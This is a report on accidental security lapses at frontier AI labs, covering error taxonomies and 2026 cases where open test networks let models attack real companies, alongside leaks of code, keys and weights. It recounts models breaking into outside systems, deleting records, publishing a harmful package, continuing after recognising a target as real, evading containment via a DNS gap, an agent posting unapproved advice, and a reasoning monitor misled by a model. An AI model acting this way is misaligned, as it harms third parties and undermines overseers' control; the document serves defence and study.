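# Unintentional security breaches by junior staff at frontier AI companies: how likely they are and how to get them reported

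## What an unintentional breach is and what it can expose

Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, train the most capable AI models. Much of the writing about security at these companies is about spies, criminals and disgruntled employees, but people who mean no harm can also cause breaches. An unintentional insider breach happens when someone with authorised access causes harm, or greatly raises the risk of it, without malice. For example, an engineer might make a private folder public, or a tester might run a risky experiment on a network that has a forgotten route to the internet.

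### Weights and test environments

A model's weights are the learned numbers that make up the trained model. Whoever copies them can run the model without its owner, and so without the owner's filters and monitoring. Weights cost a great deal to make and very little to use. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who already holds such weights would pay less than half a cent to generate a thousand tokens, or about 750 words. Both models are old now, but the imbalance explains why companies guard the weights above most other things. Nobody can recall a copy once it has spread. (Some companies publish a model's weights on purpose, and after that there is no point in guarding their own copy.)

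Frontier weights take up terabytes, which makes a bulk copy easier to notice. This helps more against a thief who has to move the weights out unseen than against an employee who has a good reason to copy them to another machine and picks the wrong one.

Companies also want to protect what they know about training. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but know-how is spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads. An employee can reveal it in a casual conversation or a conference talk, and no software will reliably prevent that.

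A mistake in a test environment can instead expose the outside world to the model. Evaluation staff test whether a model can break into computers, evade monitoring or carry out long tasks by itself. They run the riskier tests in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the model should be able to reach only the files, tools and simulated targets that the test needs. Model isolation refers to the measures that keep the model there, such as firewall rules and passwords that work nowhere else. If somebody leaves a route to the internet open, as happened in 2026, a model instructed to attack a simulated company may reach a real one. Isolation is also hard to maintain because test machines need software updates, and staff may open a temporary connection for an update and forget to close it.

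A good many people come near these things in ordinary work. RAND lists five settings in which a model needs protection, and each has its own staff:

- Training: infrastructure engineers keep the chips running and look after checkpoints, the copies of the weights that the training software saves along the way.
- Research on trained models: researchers train a model further on a narrower task, or study its internals.
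- Internal deployment: employees use the company's own models, some of them unreleased, and evaluation staff test them.
- Public service: engineers, sometimes contractors, maintain the servers that answer customers.
- Deployment on another organisation's premises: that organisation's staff run the model themselves.

Outside testers, such as government institutes and specialist firms, may send questions to a model without ever handling its weights, but they can still misconfigure the test environment. RAND notes that most uses of the weights do not require free access to the whole file, so a company can give researchers an interface that runs the model without letting them copy the weights. This is meant to prevent theft, but it also removes one way to leak the weights by mistake.

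### Who counts as an unintentional insider

The usual definition comes from a 2013 foundational study by the CERT Insider Threat team at Carnegie Mellon University. The Software Engineering Institute's *Unintentional Insider Threats* (2014), a later report by the same team, repeats it. The definition covers current or former employees, contractors or business partners who have, or had, authorised access to the organisation's network, system or data. The person must act, or fail to act, without malicious intent, and that action or inaction "causes harm or substantially increases the probability of future serious harm" to information or information systems by leaking them, corrupting them or putting them out of use.

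So a breach can happen without harming anyone. An engineer who leaves weights in a public folder over a weekend has caused one even if nobody looked at them. Failing to act can also cause a breach, as when an administrator forgets to close a departed contractor's account.

In its second study, the team added the word "unwittingly" to the fourth part to stress that such people mostly do not understand the effect of what they do. The team still meant to include people who knowingly break a rule without foreseeing the harm. Its example is a guard who knows the rule about checking badges but fails to follow it, with no idea that this will let in someone who sets the building on fire.

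A malicious insider has the same access and uses it to steal, sabotage or take revenge. Official US definitions cover both malicious and unintentional insiders. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) point out in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* that the government's National Insider Threat Task Force counts harm that an insider does "wittingly or unwittingly". The distinction matters a great deal for prevention, because background checks are designed to find a motive and an honest engineer has none. Pistillo and colleagues also argue that an AI model with authorised access is itself an insider. If a person accidentally leaves a route open in a test environment and a model takes it, the person's part is still an unintentional breach.

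Employees whose accounts outsiders steal are harder to classify. CERT counts people as unintentional insiders if they fall for phishing, which uses fraudulent messages to trick them into giving up a password or opening harmful software. Phishing and similar tricks account for 44 of the 110 cases in the Software Engineering Institute's collection. Estimates of how often well-meaning staff err are better if they count these people separately, because their number depends on how many criminals are trying to trick them. Some incidents involve both staff error and account theft, such as when an engineer unintentionally exposes a password in public code and a stranger logs in with it.

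The choice changes the picture. Greitzer, Strozer and colleagues, in *Unintentional Insider Threat*, a conference paper from the CERT project, sorted 35 cases:

| Type of incident | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Accidental disclosure, such as a file on a public website or an email to the wrong person | 49% |
| Lost or stolen portable equipment | 28% |
| Malicious code that an outsider got in by trickery | 17% |
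| Lost, stolen or discarded paper records | 6% |

If cases involving malicious code are excluded, accidental disclosure makes up about three in five of the rest. In the later collection of 110 cases, trickery by outsiders accounts for 40%. That is a larger share than in the earlier collection, probably because the team's second study set out to gather such cases. Both collections draw heavily on public sources, and companies are reluctant to report these incidents. The collections therefore help show what kinds of breach occur, but are of little use for estimating how often.

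### Slips, mistakes and violations

James Reason, a British psychologist, developed the most widely used classification of human error. According to *Error Messages* (Darby, 2014), a review of a book in which Reason looks back on these ideas, his work on it began when he was making tea, the cat howled for food, and he spooned cat food into the teapot.

That was a slip, meaning the person had the right plan but carried it out wrongly. An engineer at an AI company would make a slip by clicking the option for all users when they meant to share a folder of model weights with one team. Forgetting a step also counts. According to HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, these errors happen in familiar work that no longer takes much concentration. Training cannot eliminate them, though better design can make them rarer.

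In a mistake, the person does what they meant to do, but the plan was wrong. For example, an evaluator wrongly believes that a network is closed, perhaps because last month's was, and starts a test that would be safe only on a closed network. People in unfamiliar situations often fall back on a rule that worked somewhere similar, and HSE does recommend training for this kind of error. Darby reports that Reason considered mistakes much harder to detect than slips. The engineer who looks at the folder again may see the wrong setting at once, but the evaluator can review the whole test and find that every step went as planned.

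A violation is a knowing departure from a rule, often to get work done. For example, a new colleague needs access today, the official request takes two days, and someone passes on a shared password. The short cut helps immediately, while any harm is remote and usually never happens, so the short cut becomes a habit. A company worried about its weights should count violations together with errors, because the person who passes on the password intends no more harm than the person who clicks the wrong option. Some writers separate the two because violations are deliberate.

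In practice, the types are hard to separate. HSE warns that people often take a mistake caused by poor training for a violation. If the new colleague was told on the first day that everyone logs in this way, that person makes a mistake by using the password, while whoever passed it on commits a violation. *Prescribing errors by junior doctors*, a 2019 study that applied Reason's types in medicine, also found errors that fitted more than one type. A company can see from an access log that two people used one account, but it needs those people to explain why.

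### From error to harm

Most errors cause no harm. An error does damage only if the barriers fail, something is exposed, and someone finds it. A barrier is any check, human or technical, that can stop an error from becoming a breach. In the case of the public folder, a second engineer might have caught the setting in review, or a program that scans for public folders might have raised an alarm. If neither did, the weights are exposed, although nobody has taken them yet. What happens next depends on who finds them first, since a colleague will close the folder and check who has opened it, but a stranger may copy the weights. In a test environment, the model itself may be the first to find the gap.

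Reason (2000), in *Human error*, compared barriers to slices of Swiss cheese, with holes that keep opening, closing and moving. An accident usually happens only when the holes in many slices briefly line up. People working on the system create some holes through slips, mistakes and violations, and these tend not to last. Designers, managers and writers of procedures create others, which can lie dormant for years.

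A dormant error, or latent fault, sits unnoticed until something else turns it into an incident. Suppose an engineer opens a firewall for a software download and never closes it. Nothing happens until an evaluator, who believes the network is closed, puts a dangerous model behind that firewall. An incident report might well name the evaluator, who touched the system last and may be the most junior person involved, even though the engineer left the gap. However, a company can look for latent faults and repair them before they cause an incident, while nobody can predict which wrong button an engineer will press on a given day.

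Latent faults can also make a combination of checks less reliable than their separate miss rates suggest. Two checks that each miss one error in ten would together miss one in a hundred, provided their misses are unrelated. If both rely on the same outdated list of closed networks, the second will catch almost nothing that the first missed.

A near miss is a lapse that could have caused a breach but did not, either because a barrier held or by luck. The Software Engineering Institute uses the term more loosely. In its example, a tired employee meant to email her company's quarterly forecasts to her boss late at night, but the mail program filled in the address of a writer at a trade magazine, who thanked her the next morning. She told her boss immediately, the company demanded that the magazine destroy the data, and nothing appeared in print. This was more than a near miss, because the barriers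 had failed and an outsider had the file. Only the last step in the chain, harm, did not follow. The distinction matters for model weights, because a company cannot count on a stranger to delete them.

The chain is a simplification. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* (2025) groups the Swiss cheese model with the older Domino model, in which four of the five dominoes mainly concern the person at fault. It cautions that a model's assumptions shape what an inquiry finds. Investigators who start from an employee's error may not look for other causes.

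How likely an exposure is to cause harm depends partly on who is looking for it. RAND grades security by the strongest attacker a system can probably withstand. Level 1 is enough against amateurs, and level 2 against most professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target. Level 3 should hold against criminal syndicates and malicious insiders, level 4 against most standard operations by the leading state-backed groups, and level 5 against the top-priority operations of the most capable states. These levels don't measure how often staff make mistakes, but RAND's list of 38 ways to steal weights includes wrong configuration and extra, less secure copies. If a company with level 4 defences leaves a copy on a poorly guarded server, that copy does not have level 4 protection.

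### What "junior" can mean

"Junior" can refer to rank, time at the company or experience with a task, and someone who is junior in one sense is often not junior in another. A research director in their first week has high rank but is new to the company. A contractor may have run cloud systems for fifteen years and still not know which of the company's networks are closed. An engineer with five years at the company may be setting up an isolated test environment for the first time. Job titles do not resolve the ambiguity. In British hospitals, for example, "junior doctor" long covered everyone from new graduates to people about to become consultants.

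If HSE's account holds at AI companies, experience with a task will change the kind of errors people make as well as reduce their number, with newcomers more prone to mistakes and experienced staff to slips. Reason lists inexperience among the conditions that provoke error, along with fatigue, time pressure and understaffing, but also writes that the best people often make the worst mistakes. Tenure affects whether someone knows the local barriers and whom to tell when one fails. Higher rank often comes with wider permissions, so a senior engineer who rarely errs could still expose more than an intern who errs every week.

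Researchers can seldom separate these effects using incident records. For its phishing cases, the Software Engineering Institute recorded the industry, the type of attack and whether the data were encrypted, but not the employee's rank or time in the job. A human-error figure from such a source covers staff at all levels.

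## How test environments were opened to the internet by mistake

The best-documented lapses in model isolation came to light in July 2026. They happened at Irregular, a firm that AI companies hire to test how well their unreleased models can break into computers. Some of Irregular's test machines could reach the internet, in one case as early as January, although its customers believed the machines were sealed.

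### What happened at Irregular

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which testers hide a piece of secret information, the flag, on a machine in a made-up company's network and instruct the model to break in and fetch it. Anthropic explained in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it had told its Claude models in the prompt that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. The machines were actually connected to the internet, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew. The prompt also set no limits on where a model could look for the flag.

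When the models came across real computers, they mostly treated them as part of the exercise. In the most serious of the first three incidents, Irregular's engineers had invented a company for the models to attack, and its name matched the domain of a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked that instead. It did this in four runs and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data.

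According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the company's engineers normally check that a fictional name doesn't belong to a real company or website, but their first review missed this domain, which was not widely known. The instructions also gave the model its target's addresses inside the test network, and in the vast majority of runs the model stayed there.

Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations or more across several models for an evaluation. Reason lists time pressure among the conditions that provoke error, and this schedule leaves little time to inspect the network before a run or read the logs afterwards, though Irregular doesn't blame the deadline.

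Nobody noticed the mistake until after OpenAI disclosed, on 21 July, that its models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had missed warnings weeks before, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The disclosure prompted Anthropic to start searching its own records on 23 July. It found suspicious transcripts and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By the next day it had identified three incidents, and on 27 July it notified Irregular and tried to contact the three organisations whose systems Claude had entered. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything.

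### How many runs, and how many errors

The first search covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have obtained internet access. It found three incidents across six runs, the earliest from April. The AI agent that Anthropic used for the search missed a set of transcripts from machines that also had internet access. Staff found these transcripts in August while assembling material for METR, an independent evaluation organisation. The transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic described in a later assessment.

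| Model | Runs | What it did outside the test | Did it stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into third-party systems | It did so after it was unable to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Took data from the company with the matching name and deleted records | No, although it recognised that the company was real |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a harmful software package, which 15 real systems ran | No |
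| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into one company's application | Yes, once it concluded that the target was real |

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed them. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity, though there may have been milder ones.

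Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually late in a run, after hundreds of turns. These figures measure how often a model used internet access that had been left open by mistake. They don't measure how often staff make that mistake, because one wrong setting can affect thousands of runs, nearly all of which will look normal.

The companies' accounts differ on how many settings were wrong, which matters for estimating how often staff make such mistakes. Irregular traces the problem to a single evaluation scenario, but Anthropic describes a different fictional scenario for each of its first three incidents. Both could be right if several scenarios shared one faulty network setting. In that case, the open connection, which lasted about half a year, may have come from a single error.

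Irregular's other customers had the same problem. Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July, and on 4 August OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of its models had broken into a real website with the same name as its fictional target. Meta confirmed on 5 August that its Muse Spark model had exploited a weakness in another company's systems after a misconfiguration by Irregular. On 18 September Google confirmed that Gemini had got into the systems of three companies in May, also during an Irregular test. The Meta and Google disclosures are both in software developer Simon Willison's running log of such cases, *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”* (Willison, 2026).

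Google had known about this since July. According to the newspaper report that Willison quotes, it saw no need to disclose the intrusions because the model had done no harm and had ended each one after identifying the company as real. Google went public only after *The Wall Street Journal* contacted it. Counts based on public reports are therefore likely to miss some incidents. The companies' figures also can't simply be added together, because several models attacked the same real domain.

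### The errors and the missing barriers

The choice of company name was a mistake in Reason's sense. The engineers used the name they meant to use, but wrongly believed that nobody owned it. Irregular puts this down to "human oversight". The line in the prompt about internet access was also a mistake, since whoever at Anthropic wrote it was passing on a false belief.

The open connection is harder to classify. Anthropic calls it a misconfiguration in one place and the result of a misunderstanding between the two companies in another. It was a slip if an engineer meant to close the connection and overlooked a setting, but a mistake if Irregular's staff thought the customer wanted a connected test. Irregular's own account gives some support to the second reading. In it, the company argues that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access and promises a clearer process for agreeing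 each set-up with customers. But it also describes the access as unintentional.

These two errors need different safeguards. An automatic check for open routes will catch a slip at once, but it won't help if the engineers think the route is supposed to be open, because they will set the check to allow it. To catch that error, the two companies would have to write down what each expects and compare. None of the accounts describes a violation, such as someone knowingly skipping a required check to save time.

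Either way, the open connection was a latent fault. It did no harm in most runs, and caused a breach only when a model went looking for its target outside the test network. Several barriers could have stopped this:

- **A check of network paths before each run.** Anthropic names this first among the measures that could have revealed the problem earlier.
- **Live monitoring of logs.** This is difficult in a hacking test, as Irregular points out, because the model is supposed to attack things and ordinary monitoring tools flag most of what it does.
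- **A written agreement on the set-up.** The two companies evidently had different ideas of whether the machines were connected, or had never compared them.
- **Limits in the prompt.** Nobody had told the models which systems were off limits.
- **Review of transcripts afterwards.** Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample.

Anthropic conceded in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment itself. Earlier that year it had moved roughly 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, and had set its own computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. But this work had missed evaluations, especially those that other firms ran.

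Outside experts disagreed about how basic the failure was. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) quotes Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, who counts cutting off the internet in such tests among "basic control measures". Matt Fredrikson, who runs a competing testing firm, suggested that a firm could follow every best practice and still need new ones. Mittelsteadt has the better argument in the Irregular case, because the models used internet access that had been left open, and a simple connection test would probably have found it.

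No published report gives the rank of the people who made the mistakes or how long they had been in the job. Irregular refers only to its "engineering team". Anthropic wrote that it was following a "blameless postmortem culture", which looks for causes in systems and procedures rather than assigning personal fault, and that it was treating the fixes as if the responsibility were its alone. A blameless review could still record how experienced people were without naming them, but these companies did not publish that. The case is therefore evidence about human error in general. An intern might have left the connection open, but an intern is unlikely to have decided to rely on one layer of defence.

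### Whether to blame the set-up or the models

On 30 July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a failure to make the models behave as intended. It said the models had been misinformed and arguably had reason to think that what they saw was a simulation. By 31 August, the company blamed both kinds of failure. In its later assessment, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said they were.

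The new view rests largely on experiments in which Anthropic restarted the models from various points in the original transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. When researchers gave Mythos 5 clearer evidence that it was not in a simulation, it more often acknowledged that it might do real harm, but it carried on much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that were shown the same outputs without the preceding context were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in a way that let it continue.

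Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, and almost never questioned this. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it attacked significantly less often. The internal research model had originally stopped by itself, but it kept attacking in most of the reruns.

Irregular says its main incident shows nothing notable about any model's capabilities or behaviour, because the website had poor security and most frontier models could easily have exploited it. This is a fair point about the models' skill, but it doesn't explain why some of them continued after recognising that the target was real.

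Anthropic's revised view is more convincing than its first. It has better evidence behind it, and it goes against the interest of a company that sells models, which would benefit from blaming a network setting. The revised view still includes human error as a cause, since Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. Anthropic has also signed an agreement for METR to investigate independently for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and employees.

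This dispute matters little for estimating how often staff lapses occur. An open connection counts as one lapse however the model behaves, and the model's behaviour affects how likely the lapse is to cause harm. However, better-behaved models may make lapses harder to find. If a model detects an open connection but does not use it, the fault may remain for months because nobody has a reason to look for it.

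### What Anthropic changed by 31 August

Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models after the incidents, and briefly paused its own. It also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. According to Anthropic, both kinds of evaluation had resumed by 31 August, while some training environments were still waiting for a manual review or a new safeguard. In the meantime the company had:

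- built a program that recognises when a model probes its test environment aggressively or unexpectedly gets internet access, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person;
- moved its high-risk internal cyber tests to stronger isolation;
- extended after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier models as agents;
- begun building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

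It also asked every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to certain practices. Tests should have no internet access by default, and testers should verify this before every evaluation. They should first have the model look for ways out of the test environment, under close human supervision. They should confirm that the task can be solved, because a model whose target is offline tends to look for another target. They should also monitor each run live and end it if the model goes out of bounds.

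Under one of the rules, Anthropic now wants prompts to use instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If somebody leaves a connection open, the instruction still applies, but the claim becomes false and may lead the model to think that the real internet is a simulation.

These changes address most of the missing barriers, but some are stronger than others. When Anthropic tested its monitors on the incidents, the new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. A separate monitor, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because that reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated.

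Anthropic's clean-up also gives some idea of how common configuration errors are. When the company ran monitors over its recent internal evaluations, it found various misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a compromise outside the test environment. Earlier, in April, it had frozen changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged over 10% of them for problems ranging from broken tasks to misconfiguration. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed its monitors' warnings as false alarms. Many of the flagged problems had nothing to do with isolation, so the 10% is not a rate of open connections. But it suggests that configuration errors are routine where staff build environments quickly, and that the Irregular case was unusual mainly in its consequences.

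Semafor reported in August that Irregular had cut off all internet access for the models it tests and did not plan to restore access until it had a new process for containing them.

### Two cases with a different cause

Testers sometimes give models internet access on purpose. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, did so in a cyber evaluation from 25 to 28 July so that the models could download tools, as a human attacker would. According to the institute's report, as quoted by Willison, it found 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 runs of two challenges, and some of them targeted real people and organisations. The attempts failed, and the institute knew of no real-world harm.

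An OpenAI model was responsible for two of the 19. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks the models could attack and named several systems as out of bounds. But nobody had told the models what they were allowed to do on the open internet, which the institute considers a possible cause. On 28 July its security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers, and staff contained the activity within about an hour.

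Any human error here was in planning. Checking for open connections would not have helped, because the institute knew about this one, so an estimate of isolation lapses should leave this case out. It is still useful for comparison, because the institute was watching its network and caught the problem within three days, while the fault at Irregular went unnoticed for months. The institute's rate of 19 in 122 is not directly comparable with Irregular's much lower 1 in 10,000, because the institute counted many kinds of unsanctioned actions, including some that came to nothing.

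The second case is OpenAI's pause in training and evaluation in September. On 20 September, OpenAI was training a research model on a task that involved searching for information. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the system was supposed to send its web traffic to an offline copy of the web. The model found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the service that looks up the numerical address behind a website's name, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot.

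TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that an alarm went off within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and staff ended the run by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. This was the second pause in less than three months, Kahn noted in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026), and came only weeks after the company had announced better security for its test environments.

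It is unclear whether human error was involved. IANS quotes OpenAI as describing "a gap in our controls over network restrictions". Whoever designed those controls may have made a mistake, but the published accounts don't identify a wrong setting or a procedure that someone failed to follow. A lapse seems more likely in the two and a half hours after the alarm. The person who acknowledged the alarm may have assumed that the automatic shutdown had worked, but this is a guess. The case should be counted separately, as one of unknown cause, because grouping it with the Irregular case would overstate what is known about staff error.

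On 23 October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described how the company was resuming frontier training with stronger defences. OpenAI no longer allows frontier models to access the internet during training, as Campbell reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026). It also had its strongest models attack the new defences, and they found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet.

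## How weights, code and credentials have been exposed by mistake

At Irregular, an error let models reach the internet. Other errors have exposed a company's own files to outsiders through wrong settings on public storage, stray files in a software release, keys left in public code, copies on laptops, sharing with partners, and AI tools that act on an employee's behalf. The best-documented cases at AI companies mostly exposed code, documents and credentials. The two well-known leaks of weights both began with copies that the developer had deliberately given to outsiders.

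### Public storage settings

On 26 March 2026 the business magazine *Fortune* told Anthropic that anyone with some technical knowledge could download close to 3,000 unpublished files linked to the company's blog. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model*, traced the exposure to the system that stored material for Anthropic's website. Files uploaded there were public unless staff set them to private, which they had apparently forgotten to do for some documents. Alexandre Pauwels, a security researcher at the University of Cambridge, assessed the files for the magazine. Many were discarded images and logos, but others described an unreleased model, Mythos, and an invitation-only retreat for European chief executives.

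Anthropic closed off the files after the magazine warned it, but news of the model was public by that evening. The company blamed "human error in the CMS [content management system] configuration". It said the drafts did not involve its AI systems, customer data or security architecture, so no weights were exposed. Neither Anthropic nor the magazine said how long the files had been open.

Because uploads were public by default, an employee exposed a file whenever they forgot to change the setting. An employee who forgets once in a hundred uploads will leave about 30 of every 3,000 files public. With a private default, the same slips would at worst delay the publication of a few images.

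An older case at Microsoft shows how long such a fault can last. In July 2020 the company's AI researchers posted a download link on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They meant to share some image-recognition models, but the link opened the whole storage account, including 38 terabytes of private data, according to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*. The data included backups of two employees' computers, with passwords, secret keys and over 30,000 internal messages. The link also let anyone overwrite files, so an attacker could have planted harmful code in the models other researchers were downloading. Microsoft said the leak had exposed no customer data (Fortune, 2023).

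An administrator could hardly have spotted the problem. The employee's browser generates this kind of link, so Microsoft's cloud service kept no record of it, and the storage account still looked private. The link expired on 5 October 2021, but the next day someone extended it to 2051, perhaps because downloads had stopped working. Nobody seems to have checked what the link opened at that point. Wiz, a security company that scans the internet for such errors, reported the link in June 2023, almost three years after it first appeared. Microsoft disabled it two days later.

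### Release packaging

Anthropic confirmed another lapse on 31 March 2026, five days after the one on its website. It had published version 2.1.88 of Claude Code, its AI coding tool, on npm, a public registry from which developers install software. The package contained a source map, a file that programmers use to trace a finished program back to its source code. Anyone who installed the tool could use the map to recover more than 512,000 lines of that code in nearly 2,000 files, according to The Hacker News.

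Security researcher Chaofan Shou was the first to report the leak publicly, in a post on X. Within days, the post had more than 28.8 million views, and GitHub users had copied one public repository containing the code 82,000 times. Removing the faulty version from npm did not undo the leak. Criminals then used fake copies of the code to trick people into installing data-stealing software.

Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* that the leak did not include weights. But much of what Claude Code can do comes from the software around the model, which gives it instructions for using tools and limits its behaviour. Competitors could study this code to improve their own products, and attackers could search it for ways around the safeguards.

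Anthropic called the lapse "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach", presumably meaning that nobody had broken in. Under the CERT definition, the lapse was still an unintentional insider breach.

The kind of error is less clear. Roy Paz of the security company LayerX thought someone had bypassed the normal release safeguards, which would make it a violation. Anthropic denied this. Paz was judging from outside, and Anthropic's denial does not make the company look good, since it implies that the safeguards let the file through. An early version of Claude Code had also exposed its source in February 2025, which again suggests a gap in the procedure. A program that rejects any package with unexpected files would catch this error, provided nobody can bypass it.

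### Keys in public code

Many programs need an API key, a long password that identifies the account making a request to a service. Developers sometimes paste the key into their code, or into a settings file stored with it, and then publish the files with the key still in them. RAND cites an estimate that 5.5 of every 1,000 changes saved to GitHub contain an unprotected key, password or similar secret. The estimate shows that the error is common, but it can't serve as a rate for AI companies because it covers programmers of every kind and many keys of little value.

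In 2025 a technical employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, posted a key on GitHub that let anyone use at least 60 of the company's private models. Some were unreleased versions of its Grok chatbot, and others had apparently been trained on internal SpaceX or Tesla data. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that GitGuardian, a company that scans public code for secrets, had sent the employee an automatic alert on 2 March. The key still worked on 30 April, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team. Until then, the employee was the only person at xAI who had received a warning, and may never have read it. xAI told GitGuardian to file a report through its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding security flaws, and the code containing the key disappeared from GitHub a few hours later.

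KrebsOnSecurity reported that in July an employee of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency published another xAI key, which gave access to more than four dozen models. A company can therefore lose control of its models through a customer's mistake as well as its own.

The two people were 28 and 25 years old. Most incident reports give less personal detail, but these ages don't establish whether either person was junior. A 28-year-old may have programmed professionally for years or may have just joined the company. Both cases therefore belong with the evidence on human error in general.

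These keys let strangers use the models but not copy the weights. A company can end this access by cancelling the key, but it couldn't revoke access to weights that someone had copied.

### Laptops and partners

A copy of sensitive data is only as secure as the place where it is kept. RAND gives two examples from outside AI. A thief stole a laptop holding the personal records of 17.5 million people from an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, and a Heathrow Airport employee dropped an unencrypted USB stick in the street. The stick held the routes of security patrols. At an AI company, the equivalent might be a checkpoint left over from training, or a copy that a researcher meant to delete after an experiment. The security team may not know that it exists.

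Copies held by partners can leak too. In February 2023 Meta released its LLaMA models to researchers it approved case by case. Within days the full model was on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, according to a U.S. Senate letter (2023) from two senators to Mark Zuckerberg. Someone had posted a link on the message board 4chan, and LLaMA became the most powerful language model available to the public at the time, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to get around its approval process but defended the release as a balance between responsibility and openness. In their letter, the senators argued that Meta "should have known" the model would spread.

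In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a strong model on Hugging Face, and it turned out to belong to the French company Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that "an over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed version of an old model, VentureBeat reported. Mensch seems not to have asked for its removal, and instead suggested that the poster might credit Mistral.

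Neither leak was a slip by the developer's staff, and whoever posted the files meant to do so. If Mensch was right that the employee was enthusiastic rather than malicious, the Mistral case was a violation and still fits the CERT definition, which includes business partners. The LLaMA case is harder to classify because the poster's motive is unknown. Meta itself decided to hand out complete copies, and senior people make such decisions.

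### Advice from an AI agent

In March 2026 a software engineer at Meta asked an in-house AI agent to analyse a technical question a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted an answer there without the engineer's approval, according to internal documents seen by The Information. A second employee followed the advice, which led indirectly to the exposure of sensitive company and user data to engineers who weren't authorised to see it. The exposure lasted nearly two hours, and Meta gave it the second-highest rating on its severity scale, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*.

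The second employee acted on wrong information, which is a mistake in Reason's sense. Bad advice from a human colleague could have had the same result, but the colleague would normally have decided to give that advice. In this case, no person checked the answer before it appeared.

Futurism reported that Meta stressed the agent had made no technical changes itself. But Meta's internal report also mentioned other, unspecified problems that contributed to the incident, according to Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission*, so the employee's action was probably not enough on its own to cause it. Meta said nobody had mishandled user data, and there was no sign that the data had left the company.

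### No known accidental release by a closed lab

There appears to be no public case of staff at a closed frontier lab, one that keeps its weights private, accidentally releasing them. In 2024, RAND knew of one case, or arguably two, in which a leading model of the day had leaked irretrievably. The models were LLaMA and the Mistral model. Some later reports of leaks involve access to a model rather than a copy of its weights. In April 2026, for example, outsiders reportedly gained access to Anthropic's Mythos by guessing where it was located (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*).

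How much this silence shows depends on how such lapses become public. In most of the cases above, somebody outside the company raised the alarm:

| Case | What was open | For how long | Who raised the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft storage account | 38 terabytes of private data | Almost three years | A security company |
| xAI key, spring 2025 | Use of at least 60 private models | About two months | A scanning company and a security consultant |
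| Anthropic website files | Close to 3,000 files | Unknown | A magazine |
| Claude Code source | Over 512,000 lines of code | Copies stayed online | A security researcher |
| Meta agent incident | Internal company and user data | Nearly two hours | Unknown |

If an employee notices that a folder is publicly accessible and restricts it, outsiders usually never hear of it, so most public cases are bound to be ones that outsiders found. The table therefore does not show that companies rarely find their own errors.

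If strangers had downloaded a closed lab's frontier weights and passed them around, the news would almost certainly have come out, as it did within days for LLaMA and the Mistral model. The lack of such news is therefore good evidence that this has not happened. It is weak evidence against exposures that nobody noticed or that a company kept to itself. Weights may have sat in a public folder over a weekend, and a foreign intelligence service that found them would not have announced it. Google said nothing for two months about its models' intrusions, so companies don't always volunteer such news.

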